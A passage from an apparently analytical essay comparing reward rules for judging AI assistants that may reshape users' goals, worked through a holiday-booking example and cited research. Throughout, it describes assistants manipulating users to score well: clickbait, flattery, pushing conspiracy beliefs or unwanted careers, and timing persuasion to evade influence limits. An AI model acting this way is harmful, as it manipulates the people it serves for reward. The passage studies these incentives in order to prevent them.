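Natural-shifts reward judges each step by the goals the person might have held at that point without the agent, weighted by their probability:

U_NS = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ.

This rule lets goals develop over time, so it doesn't tie Dana to her opening request. It also gives the assistant no credit for changing what she wants.

Suppose Dana would have chosen a village on her own with probability p, and a resort otherwise. With the plan scores from earlier, the village plan scores 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.5p, and the resort plan scores 0.3p + 0.9(1 − p), or 0.9 − 0.6p. The village plan scores higher only if p is above about 0.64. If p is 0.6, for example, the resort plan scores 0.54 and the village plan 0.50.

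Nobody can observe p for Dana because she talked to an assistant. A comparison group can provide an estimate, but if 60% of the group chose villages, the group would need about 700 people for a 95% confidence interval to exclude 0.64. Even then, the estimate would describe the group, and Dana may differ from it. She sleeps badly in the heat, so she might have been almost certain to choose the mountains.

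The formula can also penalise an assistant for serving users well. Suppose an assistant leaves the odds at 60% and 40% and books whichever trip Dana comes to want. Natural-shifts reward still scores each plan by the average of the goals she might have formed, so this assistant gets 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.516, while booking the resort every time would get 0.54. An evaluator could reduce this problem by estimating p separately for people with different needs, such as good and bad sleepers.

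Carroll and colleagues show that the rule can also reward harmful influence. Left alone, Derek would keep wanting to be a poet, so the rule scores everything by that ambition. The best-scoring assistant therefore pushes him into a life he dislikes. The rule also doesn't reward helping people improve on the goals they would have formed by themselves.

Constrained real-time reward forbids influence outright. It selects the policy with the highest real-time reward, Σ_t R_{θ_t}, from those that satisfy

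P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

where ξ^θ is the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. An assistant that always led Dana to the resort would be ineligible, however well it scored.

But cognitive states include beliefs as well as goals. If Dana would not otherwise have heard about the building work on the coast, the constraint forbids the assistant from telling her. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues constructed, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is to do nothing.

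### Looking one step ahead or trusting one goal

Under myopic reward, the agent chooses each action to maximise E[R_{θ_t}], the expected reward from the current step alone. The idea is that an agent can't plan to profit from changing someone if it ignores the future. In the earlier holiday example, the agent would book Dana a village every year, because the first resort would score only 0.3.

This protection fails when influence increases the reward immediately, as with clickbait. It also fails with Derek, who likes the idea of becoming a poet as soon as the assistant encourages it. A myopic system would not push conspiracy theories on Bob while he was unconvinced, but would keep showing them to him if he already believed them. Carroll and colleagues add that a chatbot rewarded for a single reply can still use cues about the user's state of mind to flatter her.

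Privileged reward judges every step by one goal that someone has designated as the right one, θ*:

U_P = Σ_t R_{θ*}.

This makes sense if someone knows which goal deserves that status. In a simulation, a planted goal plays the same role. For real people, one proposal is to use what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested this for whole groups of people in 2004 and called it "coherent extrapolated volition".

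For Dana, θ* might be the goal she would hold after spending a week in each place. Nobody can ask that version of her before she travels, so the evaluator has to guess her goal. A person may not keep even a well-chosen θ*. If θ* is Derek's ambition to be a poet, serving that ambition causes him to lose it.

### Requiring every version of the person to benefit

The last of the five rules, ParetoUD, doesn't choose between a person's possible goals. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when cognitive state θ judges every step. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

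EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach.

ParetoUD considers only policies under which no version of the person would rather the agent had done nothing. From these, it selects a policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy in the group is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the rule with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant can encourage either career or leave Taylor undecided. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits the assistant to encourage either career. It doesn't rank the two careers, but it also doesn't require comparing the cook's ratings with the teacher's on a common scale.

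Dana's case is harder. Suppose having no plan scores 0.35 under either goal. The village plan scores 0.7 under the village goal and 0.2 under the resort goal, while the resort plan scores 0.3 under the village goal and 0.9 under the resort goal. Each plan is worse than no plan under one of the goals, so if the assistant must commit to one plan, ParetoUD permits only inaction.

However, because the rule uses expected scores, it would let the assistant choose between the plans by tossing a coin. An even chance of each plan scores 0.50 under the village goal and 0.55 under the resort goal, both above the 0.35 for no plan. The assistant could book the resort as often as seven times in eight and still pass. Yet whichever plan it booked would score worse than no plan under one of the two goals. Every mixture of the plans would fail only if having no plan scored more than about 0.52 under both goals.

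The next table shows what four of the rules recommend in examples by Carroll and colleagues. Privileged reward is left out because its recommendation depends on which goal someone chooses. Diana is the tired user whom an AI trainer could nudge to exercise.

| Rule | Bob, while unconvinced | Derek | News reader | Diana, while tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Show clickbait | Don't nudge her |
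| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news | Don't nudge her |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Show clickbait until disillusioned | Don't nudge her |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news | Don't nudge her |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD protect Bob, Derek and the news reader, but only by recommending inaction every time, which for the news reader means showing ordinary news. They also leave Diana on the couch. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. It rules out an action if the person would object to it in any state they could reach, including states that only manipulation could produce. If a flood of advertising could make Dana unwilling to accept anything but one particular resort, the objections she would have in that state could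 rule out every village.

### Penalising changes in preferences

A less rigid approach lets the agent influence people but makes influence costly. In their earlier study of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues measured how far a user's tastes had moved from "safe" tastes, meaning ones that the designers had some reason to trust. Let u_t be the user's tastes at step t, written as a list of numbers, and x_t the item she picks. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results gives the item's value to her, x_t·u_t. The distance between the tastes that recommender π produces and the safe ones is

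D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t^π − x_t·u_t^safe].

The distance is the difference between how much the user values what she picks and how much she would have valued it with safe tastes. Under the resort plan, Dana values the resort at 0.9. If she would otherwise have wanted a village, she would have valued the resort at 0.3, so the plan's distance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

The researchers used two kinds of safe tastes, those the user had at the start and those she would have developed if she had seen random recommendations. They used random recommendations as a practical substitute for their ideal baseline, a user who could consider everything available without a recommender's help. For Dana, the equivalent would be an assistant that described randomly chosen holidays. Such an assistant is easier to build than one that does nothing, but it isn't neutral. If four-fifths of the catalogue were resorts, she would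 hear mostly about resorts.

In training, the penalty becomes a weighted sum of scores:

E[r(u_t^π) + ν₁ r(u_0) + ν₂ r(u_t^random)],

where r(u) is the value of the chosen item under tastes u, u_0 is the user's initial tastes, and ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two safe standards count. With equal weights and p at 0.6, Dana's village assistant would score 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.50 = 2.00 and her resort assistant 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.94. Tripling the weight on the last term would reverse the order, with 3.00 for the village assistant and 3.02 for the resort assistant. The formula doesn't say which weights are right.

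In the simulation, the penalty raised the long-run recommender's score under users' initial tastes from −0.08 to 6.21, and under the random-recommendation baseline from −1.09 to 4.57. Its ordinary engagement score fell from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a drop of almost 30%, which a company might be unwilling to accept, though Carroll and colleagues call it slightly lower engagement. The gains in the other two scores are less surprising than they look, because training rewarded those scores directly.

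Nobody can observe a user's tastes directly outside a simulation, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from 7,500 recorded sequences of recommendations and choices, and tested it on another 2,500. They then used the model to predict how users would respond to a new recommender. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But on the random-recommendation baseline, it estimated the gap between them as 1.83 points, when the true gap was 5.66. An evaluator who relied on such a model might choose the right recommender and still badly underestimate how much the unpenalised one influenced people.

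### Removing the reward for changing the goal

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, address the agent's incentive to change the user's goal rather than the size of the change. A suggestion can affect the agent's score by leading to a better plan or by changing the goal the plan is judged against. A path-specific objective counts only what the agent gains from the better plan.

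For a single decision, ordinary final-goal scoring rewards action a with E[u(a, G(a))], where G(a) is the goal the user forms after that action and u is the plan's score under that goal. A simple path-specific version replaces it with

E[u(a, G(a₀))],

where a₀ is a baseline action, such as describing several kinds of holiday evenly. If Dana would have wanted a village after the even description, the resort plan scores 0.3 even if the assistant has made her want a resort. Promoting the resort no longer earns the assistant anything.

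This resembles natural-shifts reward, and Carroll and colleagues group the two together. It has a similar drawback, because the assistant gets no credit for helping Dana realise that she needs cool nights if the baseline description would not have led her to notice this.

The change also doesn't prevent accidental influence, such as when the isolated hut leaves Dana wanting company. Removing only the incentive is therefore safe if accidental effects are usually harmless. Farquhar and colleagues formalised this assumption as "stability", but it does not seem to hold in their own simulated recommender.

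### Setting a budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how much a system may change people, whatever its reason for doing so. They compare a policy π with a baseline policy π₀ and measure the gap between the person's average preferences under each at step t:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is a measure of distance. The policy must then meet two limits:

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

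B limits total influence across the interaction. Kanwal and Tran present δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the gap from the baseline at each step, so a policy could reach the full permitted gap in a single step. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

The total limit restricts a lasting shift more if it happens early, because the shift counts again at every later step. Suppose a conversation has ten steps, and the gap measures how much more Dana wants a resort than she would have under the baseline policy. A shift of 0.1 that appears at the first step and lasts adds 1.0 to the total, while a shift of 0.5 that appears only at the last step adds 0.5. With B at 0.6 and δ_max at 0.5, the rule forbids the small early shift and permits the large late one. Under final-goal scoring, an assistant would therefore have good reason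 to wait until the last step to persuade Dana.

The formula compares averages, so it would also miss opposite shifts that cancel out. An evaluator could avoid this by comparing the whole distribution of goals.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system could be a human tutor instead of inaction. This would allow the system as much influence as teaching normally involves. They also accept that an inaction baseline is unsuitable when someone is already on a harmful path, as in addiction. They report no experiments and leave the distance measure, the baseline and both limits for others to choose.

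### Whether the user's approval is enough

None of these rules involves asking the user what she thinks of the change. She endorses the change if she approves of how her goal developed, which is different from being satisfied with the result. Dana might enjoy the resort and still resent how the assistant talked her into it.

Kanwal and Tran include such a requirement. Let τ be the whole course of the interaction and θ_T the person's preferences at its end. They write D_refl(τ; θ_T) for how dissatisfied she would be, looking back with those preferences, and require

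D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl,

where ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the rule tolerates.

The obvious objection is that endorsement is circular, because the influence has already changed the person who approves. Once convinced, Bob would approve of having learned the "truth", and Alice was truly satisfied with her unhealthy routine. An assistant that can change what someone wants may also be able to change whether they mind being influenced. Kanwal and Tran partly address this by applying endorsement alongside their limits on influence, so approval alone can't justify a large change.

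If the objection discounts any approval that something has influenced, though, it discounts everyone's approval. Dana's original wish for quiet was also influenced, perhaps by her parents or an advertisement. Her approval is a problem when she would have approved just as readily of any other goal the assistant gave her.

An evaluator can look for this by asking people who used different assistants. Suppose 90% of those who came to want resorts approve of how that happened, and so do 90% of those who came to want villages. These equal approval rates give no reason to favour either assistant. The answers are more informative if both groups then see both kinds of trip in detail, and many in the resort group now wish they had heard about villages while few in the village group wish the reverse.

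One reply to the circularity objection is to ask the user before the influence happens. Dana could say at the start that she wants to hear about new kinds of places but doesn't want the assistant to favour those that pay it. The assistant hasn't yet had a chance to shape her answer. Alice did something similar when she told her assistant to refuse later requests for unhealthy food.

Earlier consent has limits. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguishes desires that people want fulfilled only if they still have them from desires without that condition. Dana probably wants a village only if she will still want one when she gets there, so her earlier wish shouldn't bind her. Someone who asks for help to stay sober may want that help even if she later changes her mind. An evaluator with only a list of requirements can't tell which kind of desire each one expresses.

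People may also be unable to judge a change in advance. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that through some experiences, such as becoming a parent, people learn things they could not have known beforehand and come to care about different things. A week in a village is unlikely to change someone in this way, but a year of daily conversations with a therapy chatbot might. If it did, the user's consent beforehand would be weak evidence that the conversations were good for her.

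A second reply is to ask for the user's judgment after disclosing the influence. Once Dana learns that the assistant earned a commission on resorts, she can reconsider. Disclosure helps when the user's approval depended on not knowing, but it helps much less when the influence has changed the user's standards. Bob, once convinced, may learn exactly how the system converted him and be grateful for it.

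The remaining reply is to judge how the change came about, whatever the user now thinks of it. In *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024), Nora Ammann takes up the related question of how to tell which changes to people's values are legitimate if those values are malleable. An evaluator could ask whether the assistant told the truth, presented real alternatives and left the user free to refuse. Two more of the constraints in Kanwal and Tran fit this approach. A system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

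Judging the process avoids the circularity best, because someone who hasn't been influenced in the same way can inspect it. But the standards for judging it need defending. A rule against false statements would prohibit failing to disclose the nightclub but allow a dull description of the village. A rule against one-sided descriptions would prohibit both, but someone has to decide what counts as a balanced description. And a fair process can still lead Dana to either goal.

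### Weighing earlier and later selves

Another response is to count both Dana's earlier goal and her later one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values will change should weigh the values of her past, present and future selves together. An evaluator could similarly give weight w to Dana's opening request and 1 − w to her final goal. The village assistant would then score 0.8w + 0.7(1 − w), and the resort assistant 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w). The village assistant scores higher if w is above 0.4.

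This gives neither moment complete authority, and it makes the judgment explicit. It also assumes that 0.7 from one version of Dana means the same as 0.7 from another. ParetoUD doesn't assume this, but it gives no answer when one version of Dana gains and another loses. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule will give acceptable results everywhere. They also point out that people manage to help one another through changes of mind without first agreeing on a theory of it.

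### When changing the goal is the service

People often seek help because they want their goals to change, which is a serious objection to all the rules that penalise or forbid influence. A student may sign up for a statistics course just to pass the exam and finish it wanting to be a researcher. A couple may ask an architect for a bigger kitchen and learn from her sketches that they wanted more light. Carroll and colleagues accept that beneficial influence may be the main point of educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

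A penalty for influence would rank these professionals below less able ones. A dull teacher would receive little penalty, because her students end up with much the same goals they would have had anyway. The penalty would also fall most heavily on help for people who know least, because an expert's goals have less room to change. Dana, for example, had decided almost nothing when she came to the assistant. Judging it against the goal she would have worked out alone means using a standard set by someone who didn't know what was available.

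Other influences would have shaped what she wanted without the assistant, too. She might have booked the first hotel on a search page, where businesses pay for their position. If an assistant shows her a wider range of places and she chooses one, its influence may leave her more independent. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. Schools try to shape what children value, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

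The objection is right that the size of a change does not indicate its quality. A rule that subtracts points for every departure from a baseline treats the statistics teacher and a manipulative salesman alike. For an assistant whose job is to help people form goals, a large measured influence is a reason to look more closely, but a poor reason by itself to lower the assistant's score.

The comparison with teachers is weaker as a defence of final-goal scoring. Teachers don't usually set the standard they are judged by. An outside examiner may mark the exam, colleagues can observe the lessons, and the student can ask someone else whether research is a sensible career. An architect has professional duties to her clients, and her building has to meet rules she didn't write. An assistant scored only on the user's final goal has no such check, and it may benefit more from one goal than another.

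Evaluators could instead try to remove that advantage without discouraging influence. One way is to divide each score by the best score that any available assistant can achieve under the same goal, which adjusts for the goal's difficulty. Suppose the best available village plan for Dana scores 0.7 and the best resort plan 0.9. Both her assistants would then receive 1, and neither would gain by moving her to the other goal. An assistant that made a mistake, such as booking a room in the wrong valley, would still lose marks.

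This adjustment would not penalize a good teacher for changing her students' goals, but it would not reward her for it either, since she could score just as well by helping them pursue their original goals. It also depends on accurate estimates of the best possible plan for each goal. If the evaluator underestimated how good a resort plan could be, resorts would again be the easier goal to score well on.

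### Rules an evaluator could use today

The rules need very different data. A baseline goal here is one that someone in a randomly assigned comparison group formed without an assistant or with a neutral one.

| Rule | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Myopic reward | A rating after each reply |
| Privileged reward | A list of requirements that someone has chosen as authoritative |
| Natural shifts or path-specific scoring | Baseline goals, and each plan's score under them |
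| Penalised sum | The same, plus each user's opening goal and a choice of weights |
| Difficulty adjustment | The best score that several assistants can reach under each goal |
| Limits on total and per-step influence | Goals at several points with and without the assistant, a distance measure and chosen limits |
| Endorsement | Answers from users of different assistants after disclosure |
| Constrained real-time reward | The probability of every sequence of goals and beliefs, with and without the assistant |
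| ParetoUD | Every goal the user could reach, and the score for having no plan under each |

Ratings after each reply are the easiest of these data to collect, but they offer little protection, because flattery can raise them immediately. A list of authoritative requirements suits tasks where someone other than the user has a right to set the standard, through a building code or a course syllabus, for example, but it doesn't suit Dana's holiday.

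Natural-shifts scoring is feasible now for groups of users. The evaluator would collect goals from a comparison group, score every plan against a sample of them, and report the average alongside the ordinary final-goal score. If the evaluator also collected users' opening goals, it could calculate the penalised sum. Both methods need a reliable way to score a plan against someone else's requirements, but not a model of how people's minds work.

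Applying the limits Kanwal and Tran propose would take more work. Stopping Dana at every turn to ask what she wants could itself shape her goal. Evaluators could instead interrupt each person once, at a random point, and combine the answers to estimate how goals develop across the group.

No finite experiment can show that an assistant exactly satisfies the constraint in constrained real-time reward, so an evaluator would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. ParetoUD requires even more evidence, because it depends on goals that perhaps nobody in the experiment will form. For now, evaluators can fully apply these two rules only with simulated users whose goals and responses to suggestions are known.

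The evaluator should choose any baseline, weights or limits that a rule needs before seeing any results. In Dana's case, changing p from 0.6 to 0.7 reverses the natural-shifts ranking, and a different weight can reverse the ranking under the penalised sum. Publishing the separate scores under the opening, final and baseline goals would let readers see whether an assistant's lead depends on such a choice.
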